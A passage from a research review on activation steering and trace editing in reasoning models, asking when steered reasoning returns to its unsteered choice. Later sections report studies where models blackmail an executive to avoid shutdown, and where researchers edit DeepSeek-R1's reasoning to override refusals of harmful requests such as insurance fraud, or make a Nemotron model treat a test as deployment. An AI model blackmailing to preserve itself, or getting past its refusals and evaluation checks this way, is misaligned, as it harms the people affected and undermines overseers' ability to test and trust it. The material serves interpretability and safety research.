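|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the higher average payoff | An explicit instruction and a simple sum | Fairly common, if the trace does the sum |
| The prompt only describes the two options | The model's habit of comparing expected values | Occasional, and more likely when the gap in value is large |
| The options are equally good, or the choice is a matter of taste | Nothing | Rare |
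| The intervention changes how the model understands the request | A standard that is itself distorted | Very rare |

Ou's experiments provide some direct evidence on the last row. Warnings led to a clean return to the real task in under 5% of answers.

A model can still fail to recover when its standard is intact, as in the tool-calling traces where it dismissed an obvious obstacle. The standard lets the model notice the conflict, but the vector can still affect how much weight the model gives it.

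The model may also correct the wrong thing. The fear-steered Qwen3-8B corrected its remark about shaking but not the reasoning behind its choice. If odd-looking text triggers restarts, a vector that produces both a frightened tone and a cautious choice may lead the model to fix the tone but keep the cautious choice.

Steering strength should also affect off-topic features and preferences differently. With an off-topic feature, a stronger push makes the error more obvious until the text breaks down, which would explain a peak in returns at intermediate strengths. With a preference, a stronger push might only make the model choose the $5 sooner and with fewer doubts, so returns could become steadily rarer as strength increases.

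It is hard to say whether a reasoning model would return more often than Llama-3.3-70B restarted. Reasoning training makes a model constantly re-check its work, which gives it more chances to reconsider, but most of those checks end with the answer it already had. The models in the emotion experiments also had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the chat models of about that size hardly ever restarted.

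A direct test would use the same lottery with and without a sentence asking for the higher average payoff, and compare how often steered traces that have already proposed the $5 go on to choose the gamble. Comparing flip rates wouldn't be enough, because the sentence would also make the unsteered model gamble more consistently. That raises *a* in the equation and makes the choice harder to flip even if the model never reconsiders.

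Researchers could then reverse the standard. If the prompt is to avoid any chance of ending with nothing, the unsteered model should take the $5, and a vector for boldness should push it toward the gamble. If the steered model returns to the $5 in its reasoning, that would show it was checking its choice against the prompt's standard, since expected value alone would favour staying with the gamble.

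## Does the effect last better when the reasoning is steered or when the final answer is?

The evidence so far suggests that steering a model's reasoning trace has a larger and more lasting effect than steering its final answer. Researchers read the model's choice from the answer, but the model reconsiders in the trace. When Tak and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B only while it reasoned about lotteries, its choices shifted about as much as when they steered everything it wrote. Nobody seems to have published the opposite test for a preference, steering only the final answer, so the comparison is incomplete.

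### Two routes to the same choice

Suppose a fear vector is applied throughout a run, and the model's final answer is the sure $5. The vector could have caused that choice directly, by changing the activations at the answer tokens so that "$5" became more probable whatever the trace concluded. Or it could have caused it through the text, by making a sentence such as "I only play once" more likely to appear in the trace. The model would then have conditioned its answer on that sentence as it would on any other.

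The steering vector stops affecting the model's output directly as soon as the researchers switch it off, but a sentence the model wrote in its reasoning trace under steering stays there and can affect everything the model writes afterwards.

The two routes should also differ in whether the trace matches the answer. With only the direct route, the trace would favor the gamble but the final answer would be the $5, whereas with only the text route, the two would agree. Cox and colleagues saw both patterns in ordinary chat models. The Messi trace supported the steered answer, while the limes trace contradicted it.

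They argue that cases like the limes show a vector changing the answer directly, without going through the written reasoning. Since they steered the trace and the answer together, these cases don't show how much of the effect on the answer comes through the reasoning and how much comes directly. They suggest switching the vector off just before the answer phrase but leave this to future work.

The researchers' design rules out the simplest way a vector for "yes" could have changed the answer directly, which is by always favouring one letter. The model had to answer A or B, and they randomised which letter meant "yes". To succeed, the vector must therefore have affected how the model interpreted the options.

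The text route doesn't require the trace to mention the inclination. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) looked at prompts with hints that pointed to a particular answer, and reports that traces written under a hint carried part of its effect on the answer even when they never mentioned it. A trace written under a fear vector might likewise favour the $5 without using any words that express fear.

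### Steering the trace, the answer, both or neither

To separate the routes, researchers have to control the trace and the answer independently. The basic experiment has four conditions, in which the vector is on during the trace, during the answer, during both or during neither. Two more conditions change what the answer tokens have to read:

| Condition | What the researchers do | What it measures |
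|---|---|---|
| Neither | Run the model normally | The unsteered choice |
| Answer only | Keep the trace from an unsteered run and steer the answer | The direct route, against a trace that usually favours the gamble |
| Trace only | Let the model write a new trace under steering, then switch the vector off | What the trace passes on to an unsteered answer |
| Both | Leave the vector on throughout | The total effect |
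| Transplanted trace | Copy the text of a steered trace into a fresh, unsteered run | The effect of the words alone |
| No trace | Close the thinking section at once and steer the answer | The direct route, with no reasoning to help or oppose it |

Whether the model keeps its old reasoning trace or writes a new one matters a great deal. The steering vector can't change the reasoning in an old trace, so if steering fails to change the model's choice, that result doesn't show what the vector would have done to a new trace.

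Removing the reasoning trace may change the model's answer even without steering, so this condition needs its own unsteered baseline.

Sampling also adds noise. Traces sampled from the same prompt may differ widely in how strongly they affect the final answer, so transplanting only one could give a misleading result. Researchers would need to transplant many traces per prompt and average the results.

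### Switching the vector off doesn't clear the trace

In both the trace-only and transplanted conditions, an unsteered answer follows a steered trace, but the conditions differ in what the model has stored about that trace.

At each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token from the residual stream. To process a later token, it compares a query computed from that token with the keys to determine how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes a weighted average of the values. The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

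If the researchers added a vector while the model wrote the trace, the stored values contain it. Take a layer just above the one they steered, and let W be the weights that turn the stream into a value. For a trace token with stream h, the stored value is

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

An answer token that gives a total share m of its attention to the trace then reads

ordinary content + m·αWv

If m is 0.4, a made-up value, the answer token receives 40% of αWv even though it isn't steered itself. This calculation leaves out the normalisation of each layer's input and the changes to the keys. How much this matters depends on W, which might pass the fear direction on or mostly discard it.

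When researchers transplant the trace, the fresh run recomputes all the keys and values from the words, so the term m·αWv disappears. This tests whether the words alone affect the choice. The trace-only condition tests whether the effect survives, by whatever means, after the steering stops. That is more useful to know for someone who plans to steer a model only while it thinks.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between experiments that edit the reasoning text and experiments that replace the hidden states of its tokens. It applies both to the same items to measure how much their results differ.

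There is direct evidence that trace tokens carry more than their words. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on pairs of questions such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon does. They aligned the two traces so that both ended with the same kind of concluding phrase, differing in the number. Then they copied the activations of that number from one run into the other, without changing the text, and measured how far the final answer moved:

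shift = (score after copying − score before) / (score in the other run − score before)

Here the score measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. A shift of 0 means that copying had no effect, and a shift of 1 means that the model favours the other answer as strongly as it did in the other run. In the main example, copying a single token's activations produced a shift of up to about 0.5.

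Zhang and colleagues describe this as highly effective at flipping the answer. If both runs were about equally sure of their answers, though, 0.5 marks only a tie between the two answers. That is still a large effect for one token whose visible text stayed the same. A steering vector changes the activations at every token in the trace, which could make the hidden effect larger, but it changes them less than replacing them would.

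Copying the trace token's activations had less and less effect in later layers. At about the depth where this effect declined, changes to the last tokens before the answer began to matter, apparently because the information had reached those tokens by then. Adding a vector to the trace above that depth should therefore affect the answer less.

Tak and colleagues added their vectors at layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, roughly 70% of the way up. The attention heads that attended most to the reasoning trace were between 50% and 79% of the way up in the distilled 7B Qwen model, and between 25% and 50% in the distilled Llama model. If Qwen3-4B resembles the distilled Qwen model, its answer tokens could well have attended to steered values after steering was turned off.

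### A worked example

Suppose researchers run the choice between a sure $5 and a one-in-ten chance of $100 in five of these conditions. All the rates below are invented:

| Condition | Chooses the $5 | Change from unsteered | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | – | – |
| Answer only | 35% | +25 points | 42% |
| Trace only | 60% | +50 points | 83% |
| Both | 70% | +60 points | 100% |
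| Transplanted trace | 50% | +40 points | 67% |

The text of the trace accounts for 40 of the 50 points in the trace-only condition, and the other 10 must come from the stored keys and values. So two-thirds of the total effect remains when only the text is kept, and five-sixths remains when the model also keeps its stored keys and values.

The shares for answer-only and trace-only steering add up to 125%, which is possible if the size of one effect depends on whether the other is present. Researchers often define a total effect as the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, as *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) does, but that works only when there is no such dependence.

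The effects of steering the trace and steering the answer overlap here. Steering only the answer raises the rate from 10% to 35%, steering only the trace raises it to 60%, and steering both raises it to 70%. The combined gain is 60 points, less than the 75 points from adding the separate gains, because that sum counts the overlap twice. Steering the answer adds only 10 points when the trace is already steered, and steering the trace adds 35 when the answer is already steered.

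Adding the two effects counts some runs twice. Out of 100 unsteered runs, 90 end on the gamble. Steering the answer would flip 25 of these, and steering the trace would flip 50. If the two effects are independent, about 90 × (25/90) × (50/90) ≈ 14 runs are in both groups. Steering both can flip each of those only once, so it should flip about 25 + 50 − 14 = 61 runs, close to the 60 in the table.

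A range for each route is therefore better than a single share. In this example, the direct route accounts for 10 to 25 points and the trace for 35 to 50. If a single number is needed for each, averaging the two orders gives 17.5 points (29%) for the direct route and 42.5 points (71%) for the trace.

The routes can also interact in the other direction. A fearful trace might leave the model undecided, so that a small push on the answer determines which answer it gives. The total effect would then be larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

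Small experiments can't measure these differences well. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need nearly 400 runs per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing the 60% in the trace-only condition from the 50% with a transplanted trace.

### Steering only the reasoning of Qwen3-4B

In an appendix, Tak and colleagues compare steering only the reasoning trace with steering every generated token, using one model at a steering strength of 40. They compared how often the model gambled, how it valued gains, how it weighted stated probabilities, and where it drew the line between acceptable and unacceptable losses. Steering only the trace changed some details but did not reliably make the overall shift smaller.

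They conclude that a substantial part of the vector's influence runs through the reasoning. Their result supports this, but they had no answer-only condition, so the vector's direct effect on the answer is largely unmeasured. Their comparison shows that steering the answer adds little once the trace has been steered, but not how much the answer would have moved if it alone had been steered. In the worked example, trace-only steering and steering everything also give fairly similar results, 60% and 70%, yet steering the answer alone moves the choice by 25 points.

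The result also does not show that the text of the steered reasoning caused the effect. The model generated the answer directly after the steered trace in the same run, so the answer tokens could still attend to the keys and values stored during steering. Transplanting the traces into an unsteered Qwen3-4B would settle this, and it would take little extra work because the steered traces already exist.

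A strength of 40 is also at the top of the range that worked well for this model. If the vector has already shifted the choice about as far as it can, also steering the answer would change little. The two conditions might differ more under weaker steering.

The tests with thinking off come closest to showing the effect of steering only the final answer, and their choice curves were nearly flat. This result is equally consistent with steering having only a weak direct effect on the answer and with the model understanding the task less well without thinking.

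### Steering only the answer

The answer-only condition does exist for mathematics. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, steered reasoning models toward correct solutions by subtracting the average activations of wrong solutions from those of right ones. They computed one vector from the trace tokens and another from the answer tokens. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, were:

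| What they steered | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8% |
| Answer only | 86.6% |
| Trace and answer, with one shared vector | 86.7% |
| Trace and answer, with a separate vector for each | 88.1% |

Answer-only steering gained 0.8 points, about a third of the 2.3 points gained by steering both the trace and the answer, each with its own vector. This is weak evidence that most of the benefit came from steering the trace. The 0.8-point gain is about 11 problems out of 1,319, and the model sampled its text at random, so another run could easily produce a difference of that size. There was also no trace-only condition, so the remaining 1.5 points might include an interaction between the two vectors.

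The comparison between the shared and separate vectors has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues also selected the example solutions for the separate vectors more carefully, which may explain some of the improvement.

They point out that steering the answer can't do much for accuracy when the trace contains no correct solution for the model to read. Steering a preference isn't limited in this way, because a vector can push the answer toward the $5 whether or not the trace contains a good argument for it. But an unsteered trace usually ends with the conclusion that the gamble is better, and the vector has to overcome that conclusion within a few tokens. It's hard to guess which of these two factors matters more.

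A vector's effect may also depend on where researchers extract it. In a small, informal experiment, a researcher fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write a useless trace followed by a good answer. The researcher then compared the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's to make one vector at the start of the trace and another just after the closing tag.

Subtracting the vector from the start of the trace restored coherent reasoning, and at a high enough strength it removed the effect of the fine-tuning, whereas subtracting the other vector made the answer less helpful and more like the useless trace. Adding that second vector made the model try harder to answer the question. The researcher guesses that it controls how closely the answer follows the trace, and that subtracting it therefore spreads the trace's faults into the answer.

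This is weak evidence, since the steered text was often ungrammatical or stuck on one token, and neither vector had much effect on the original model. But it suggests that testing the same fear vector on both the reasoning and the answer could mislead researchers. If a vector built from one part worked poorly in the other, they might conclude that steering there is ineffective when they only had the wrong vector. A fair test would build a separate vector for the answer and tune its strength separately.

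Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Direction* that steering DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B affected refusals much more when the model wrote a new reasoning trace under steering than when it kept its old one. The new trace alone preserved about half of the effect.

### How the answer reads the trace

The text route works only if the answer tokens use what the trace contains. Zhang and colleagues found that in their three distilled models, the answer tokens attended substantially to the trace and much less to the question and instructions. The opening and closing tags received very little attention, so they don't seem to hold a summary of the reasoning.

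Chen and colleagues followed this attention token by token. They marked each position in the trace with a number t from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and computed where each answer token was reading on average:

reading position = sum of (attention to each trace token × its t)

The attention weights here add up to 1 over the trace. In correct solutions, the model's attention usually moved forward through the trace as it wrote out its answer, and returned repeatedly to a few important places, such as the conditions of the problem, the plan, and the conclusion. Three annotators looked for this pattern in 200 solutions. They agreed that it was present in 159 of 171 correct solutions and 3 of 26 wrong ones, and disagreed about the other three solutions.

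The association is strong, but it doesn't show that orderly reading causes correct answers. A clear trace might produce both the orderly reading and the correct answer. Attention weights also show only where a token reads from, not how much that information affects its output.

The pattern may not apply to a choice between two options either. A model answers a word problem in several steps, so it can work forward through the trace. If the final answer is just "B", the model has to draw on the whole trace at once to produce a single token, and the choice depends mainly on how it weighs an early argument for the $5 against a later one for the gamble.

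In some examples from Zhang and colleagues, attention from the answer tokens followed several stretches of the reasoning trace in parallel. These stretches often started or ended at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often separate one attempt at a solution from the next. The answer therefore seems to draw on several attempts, including ones the model had moved on from.

An example from Chen and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had to work out how many cubes Gage has. He had 10 red and 12 blue cubes, and a friend gave him 8 red and 5 blue ones, which makes 35. The wording is ambiguous, and for most of a long trace full of "wait" the model treats the 10 and 12 as the numbers after the gift, which gives 22. Near the end it infers that the gift would then be irrelevant and writes that the total should be 35 rather than 22.

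The final answer then returns to the earlier reading and is wrong. The trace had corrected the mistake, but it contained many more sentences supporting 22, and the model could attend to all of them when generating the answer. The paper describes such mismatches as rare. They may be more common for preferences, where the abandoned argument is still a good reason to choose the other option.

Suppose that six sentences of a fear-steered trace favor the $5 and the last one switches to the gamble. If the vector is still on during the answer, it pushes toward the $5, which most of the trace also supports. Such a switch would be more likely to last into the answer if the model stated its new conclusion clearly and gave a reason for it.

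### Where a return can happen

The evidence suggests that steering the trace has a longer-lasting effect than steering the final answer when Qwen3-4B chooses between lotteries. Evidence from refusals, and much weaker evidence from mathematics, suggests the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. These are small models, and the full DeepSeek-R1 may depend less on its trace. Zhang and colleagues found that writing a trace raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 10 percentage points in the distilled models and about 5 in the full one. It hardly improved the full model's answers to everyday requests.

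Ordinary chat models may behave differently. Cox and colleagues found many answers that didn't follow from the reasoning before them, which suggests that steering affects the answer more directly when a model hasn't learned to rely on a long trace. A strong enough vector could presumably force a particular answer token in any model, but that answer would contradict the reasoning.

Steering the reasoning trace gets much of its effect by changing sentences that later sentences build on. It can fail for the same reason, because a sentence that goes against the vector can also influence the sentences after it. Answer-only steering begins after the model has finished reasoning, so the model has only a few tokens in which to choose an answer and no steered conclusion to reconsider.

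Reasoning in writing can sometimes fully restore a model's accuracy after an intervention that disrupts its direct answers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tested Gemma-4-26B, a Google model that accepts images, on questions about whether pictures match in their objects or in the relations between them. Disabling three attention heads reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but when the model wrote out its reasoning first, it got every question right with the heads still disabled. Overcoming a steering vector is probably harder, because the vector also pushes the replacement reasoning toward the steered option, while disabling heads still lets the model reach the answer another way.

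Steering only the trace can also make the answer return to the unsteered choice when the reasoning never did. In the worked example, the model takes the $5 in 70 of 100 runs with the vector on throughout, but in only 60 if the vector is turned off before the answer. In some of the ten runs that make up the difference, the trace may have settled firmly on the $5, and the answer may have gone back to the gamble only because the steering had stopped. To count real returns, researchers should leave the vector on until the model has stated its choice and check that the trace had already turned back to the gamble.

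## What becomes of a sentence written into the reasoning?

Researchers can also steer a reasoning trace by editing its text while the model is still writing, without changing the activations directly. In experiments on blackmail, refusals and mathematics, models often responded to an inserted sentence and then continued toward their original decision. Whether the sentence has a lasting effect seems to depend on how often researchers repeat it and how much of the trace the model wrote itself.

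### Resampling and insertion

Suppose a trace has reached "The gamble is worth $10 on average", and researchers want the next sentence to favour the sure $5. They can resample, which means deleting whatever the model wrote next and letting it try again until it writes something suitable, such as "But I'd probably leave with nothing". If the model writes such a sentence 5% of the time at that point, this will take 20 attempts on average. Alternatively, they can insert their own sentence, such as "I should take the $5", and let the model continue from there.

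Researchers call resampled text on-policy, because the model produced it in that context. Text is off-policy if the model would be unlikely to write it there. Resampling can only produce sentences the model sometimes writes. Insertion can add any sentence, but the model may treat it as a mistake.

Resampling can also measure how much a sentence matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B worked on hard mathematics problems. For each sentence, they continued the trace 100 times with it and 100 times from just before it, then compared the final answers:

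importance = D(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move further apart. The first set includes only runs where the replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including backtracking, mattered more than sentences that did calculations.

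In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began with five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, and its chance of ending on the right answer fell steadily until sentence 12. In sentence 13, it set out to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion led to 19, which is correct because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The model then noticed the conflict, rechecked its work and explained the earlier mistake. Here, the decision to calculate the answer another way overturned the wrong one. This is only one example, and Bogdan and colleagues didn't formally study error correction.

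### Removed content that comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied resampling to a model's decision to blackmail an executive. The model acts as a company's email assistant and reads that the executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. They tested four reasoning models, including a later version of the full DeepSeek-R1, and collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each model.

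The model can write the same thing again after a sentence is deleted. The researchers therefore regenerated the text after each deletion, deleted the closest match to the original sentence, and counted the rounds until the content stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category in all four models. Important planning sentences were harder to remove.

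Removing the self-preservation statements hardly affected the decision. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points on an evenly split two-way choice. Removing plans had a larger effect.

The same could be true of a fear-steered trace. "That scares me" may be easy to remove and matter little, while "I'll pick whichever option can't leave me with nothing" may keep coming back and determine the choice. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would fit the "I'm shaking" trace from Qwen3-8B.

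### A new plan, but the same decision

Macar and colleagues also added sentences meant to deter the model from blackmail or whistleblowing, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical question. They compared the text just before and after each added sentence. In the table, "ignored" means the model carried on as before, and "new plan" means it changed its approach. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

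| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's trace | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
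| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones. But their effects on the final decision clustered near zero, while resampled sentences cut the blackmail rate by up to 100%. Many of the off-policy sentences may therefore have diverted the reasoning only briefly.

The table can't show when that happened, because the comparison covers only the first 128 characters after the new sentence. The comparison also counts a change of plan in any direction. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" moved the model from thinking about a passcode to how to use the affair.

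Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy sentences partly to error correction. Resampled sentences may also have more effect because they fit their context better. For example, the resampled "However, that's speculative" objects to an idea the model has just proposed, whereas the handwritten "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. On mathematics problems, the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones, so models don't always disregard text they wouldn't have written.

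### Saying it more than once

An informal comparison of ways to edit traces came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tried to make DeepSeek-R1 comply with harmful requests, comply when told that refusing would lead to retraining, and avoid blackmail. They also tried to stop a Nemotron model, from Nvidia's open family, from treating a task as a test, and targeted cheating on tasks in a third model. They compared three methods:

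- replacing a phrase such as "I should refuse" with a prepared sentence whenever it appeared
- inserting the prepared sentence at random positions, about once every tenth of the trace
- resampling until the phrase disappeared, with up to ten attempts

Random insertion worked best in most of the five settings. Replacement worked best only on cheating, and resampling didn't help in any setting. Editing the trace also improved on a carefully optimised prompt alone. Without that prompt, however, every method stayed near 0% on harmful requests, because R1 refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit.

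Resampling probably did worse here than in Macar and colleagues' work because the researchers used it only to remove a phrase, and the model could still express the same intention in other words. Macar and colleagues instead chose replacements with a particular meaning. Random insertion also had an advantage because it usually made every edit it was allowed, while the other methods acted only when the target phrase appeared.

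In one example, a user asked R1 for advice on insurance fraud, and the researchers replaced the refusal in R1's reasoning trace with "I will help with this request". R1 then wrote that it should reconsider because this was fraud, and refused. When the researchers replaced that second refusal too, R1 stopped backtracking and complied.

A single edit to the Nemotron model's reasoning prevented it from backtracking. The model wrote "Wait, but" before noting a sign that it was being tested, and the researchers replaced those words with "So this is clearly deployment, not evaluation". The model then continued without contradicting the inserted sentence and acted as if it were in normal use. The edit removed a marker word and also asserted a conclusion, so the example doesn't show which of the two changes prevented the backtracking.

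The researchers don't report how often later reasoning contradicted the inserted text, but they examined 30 failures of the replacement method on harmful requests. In 25 of them, their search had missed a refusal in different words, such as "I should decline this request". In the other 5, the trace complied but the final answer didn't, so a model can give an answer that goes against an edited trace without backtracking in the trace.

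### Recovering from a bad start

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* tests what happens when the inserted text is unhelpful. Researchers started the traces of R1-distilled models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with reasoning that was empty, irrelevant, about a slightly different question, or wrong. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value. Yet the larger models could identify irrelevant reasoning as unhelpful almost perfectly when asked directly.

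The researchers read 60 continuations from the 70-billion-parameter model that each began with the first tenth of an irrelevant trace. Among 30 successes, the model noticed in the trace that it was on the wrong problem 16 times, returned to the question only in its final answer 9 times, and got the answer right by chance 5 times. Among 30 failures, it kept following the irrelevant reasoning 28 times. It paused to re-evaluate in 29 of the failures, but only checked its work within the reasoning it was already following.

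When the reasoning started with a wrong solution or a complete trace about a slightly different question, adding "But wait, let me think again" after it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

Models recover much better when they wrote most of the trace themselves. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct traces from nine models and cut each one at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In most of their tests, they changed only the last step before the cut, for example by adding a wrong step, an invented fact or a passage from Wikipedia. They then sampled eight continuations and counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer.

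Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, though weaker in small models and after early edits. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the trace. Expressions of doubt helped the models recover. When the researchers paraphrased the whole trace instead, the model expressed less doubt afterwards and its accuracy fell, even though the content was still correct.

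These models recovered more often partly because the researchers used only problems that all nine could solve. But the amount of intact reasoning probably matters too. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) supports this, since a single wrong first step typically lowered accuracy by only 3.7% to 11.4% and didn't affect Qwen3-235B-A22B. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors meaningfully harmed every model except the full R1.

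When a fear vector is on from the first token, the model has no unsteered reasoning to return to. In that respect, steering this way is more like replacing the whole start of a trace than changing one step.

### When the vector affects the correction

An inserted sentence can influence later text, but it leaves the model's own computations unchanged. A steering vector also affects the tokens in which the model might correct the steered choice.

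As an invented example, suppose the model has five chances to write an objection to "I should take the $5". If it writes one 30% of the time at each chance, at least one objection will appear in 83% of runs (1 − 0.7^5). If a vector halves the chance to 15%, that falls to 56%. A modest effect on each sentence can therefore add up over a trace. The vector could also weaken the objections that the model does write.

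*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence that a vector can affect how a model handles inserted text. The researchers put wrong sums, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the traces of Qwen3-4B and three R1-distilled models. On primary-school word problems, the distilled models corrected the mistake in the trace less than 6% of the time, but in 55% to 78% of cases they left the trace wrong and still gave the right final answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the mistake in the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the final answer in another 20.1%.

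Silent corrections may be rarer for preferences, because an answer that only says "B" contains no working in which to put the mistake right.

Phan and colleagues then built a "critique vector" from the activations at the answer tokens. They took the average over runs where a wrong trace led to a right answer, and subtracted the average over runs where both were right. When they projected the vector for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model onto the vocabulary, "Wait" came out on top. Adding the vector at every step raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. (The 77% is higher than the combined rate above, perhaps because this test used a different prompt and sampled the text at random.)

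So a vector can strongly affect whether a model recovers from the same inserted mistake. But this vector came from examples of recovery, and a fear vector might affect correction much less.

### Which lasts longer?

No published study seems to compare an inserted sentence with a steering vector on the same choices. In the prefilling test by McKenzie and colleagues, restarts improved the response far more reliably once the vector was off. This suggests that models recover more easily from text alone, but the test covered only off-topic writing in an ordinary chat model.

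An experiment with hints gives indirect evidence about reasoning models. Like a steering vector, a hint in the prompt is present while the model writes every sentence. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They chose 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied increasingly long portions of each into runs of the same model without the hint. The more of a trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

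The hint had apparently biased many sentences slightly, and none was odd enough to make the unhinted model backtrack immediately. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. A model may therefore be less likely to correct text written under a constant influence than a single conspicuous inserted sentence. But the researchers selected traces in which the hint had succeeded, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

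To compare the two interventions directly, researchers could start both at the same point in the trace. They could interrupt the model right after each intervention, make it answer, and adjust the vector until it lowers the chance of gambling as much as inserting "I should take the $5" does. They would then let both traces continue and compare how often the model gambles under each intervention. A third condition, with the vector on for only one sentence, would show whether the vector's effect lasts longer because the vector stays on or because the model wrote the steered sentence itself.

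## How can a real return be told from hesitation or from steering that failed?

A run can look like a return when the model switched choices as it sometimes does without steering, or when the vector never affected the choice and there was nothing to undo. In both cases the trace can contain a "wait" and end on the unsteered choice, so a single trace is rarely enough to identify a real return.

### Changing course without a vector

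Cheng and colleagues found that unsteered models often write "wait" after proposing an answer and, in a minority of runs, then propose a different one. Their questions had correct answers, so models could change their answers much more or less often when choosing between a sure $5 and a gamble.

*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one source of hesitation. A reasoning model forms a guess as soon as it reads the question, and if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess, it tends to re-examine its work excessively. An unsteered model might therefore lean toward the $5 because it is certain, calculate that the gamble is worth twice as much, write "wait" and switch. A fear-steered model that returned could produce the same trace.

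A fear vector might work by changing that first guess. The hesitation would then be ordinary, but the run would still be a return, because the vector caused the move toward the $5. Researchers therefore need to know how often traces start on the $5 and how often they leave it, with and without the vector.

### A vector that steers one model but not its sibling

Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, report a case of failed steering that would be easy to mistake for self-correction. They built 470 test items covering 11 kinds of cognitive bias, including base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is) and the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together more likely than one of them alone). Their main measure is the lure rate, the share of answers that show the bias.

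They trained a linear probe on activations from before the model started writing, then added the probe's direction at a constant strength during the run. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture. The steering tests used three categories of bias that the models were vulnerable to.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
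|---|---|---|
| Lure rate without steering, all 470 items | 33.2% | 25.5% |
| Range of the lure rate across steering strengths | 37.5 points | 5.0 points at layer 31 |
| Pattern as the strength changes | Steady rise or fall | Small movements up and down |

Llama's lure rate rose from 31% at a steering strength of 5 to 69% at −5, with no incoherent outputs. Liu and Sreedhar steered the distilled model at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, and found no consistent response. The published percentages would fit a test of 80 items, on which 5 percentage points is four answers, so chance could easily explain the changes in that model.

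The lure rate, like a flip rate, counts only final answers, so the result isn't evidence that the vector biased the distilled model too and that the model then corrected itself while reasoning.

Liu and Sreedhar conclude only that this kind of vector can fail to control the distilled model even though a linear probe can still detect the bias in the model's activations.

Their unsteered results suggest that reasoning models avoid some of these biases. The lure rate was 19.6% for the 32-billion-parameter instruct version of OLMo 3 and 0.4% for the thinking version. However, avoiding a bias in an unsteered run is different from overcoming a vector that pushes toward it. The researchers also caution that a model can avoid the lure and still answer incorrectly.

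### What could have gone wrong with the steering

The simplest explanation is that the push was too weak. Liu and Sreedhar scaled their vector to length one, so its effect depends on how long the residual stream is. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, instead set the push to a fixed fraction c of the stream's length:

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d

Here d is the vector scaled to length one, and ‖h‖ is the length of the stream at that layer. For example, a push of length 5 would be 25% of a stream of length 20 but only 5% of a stream of length 100.

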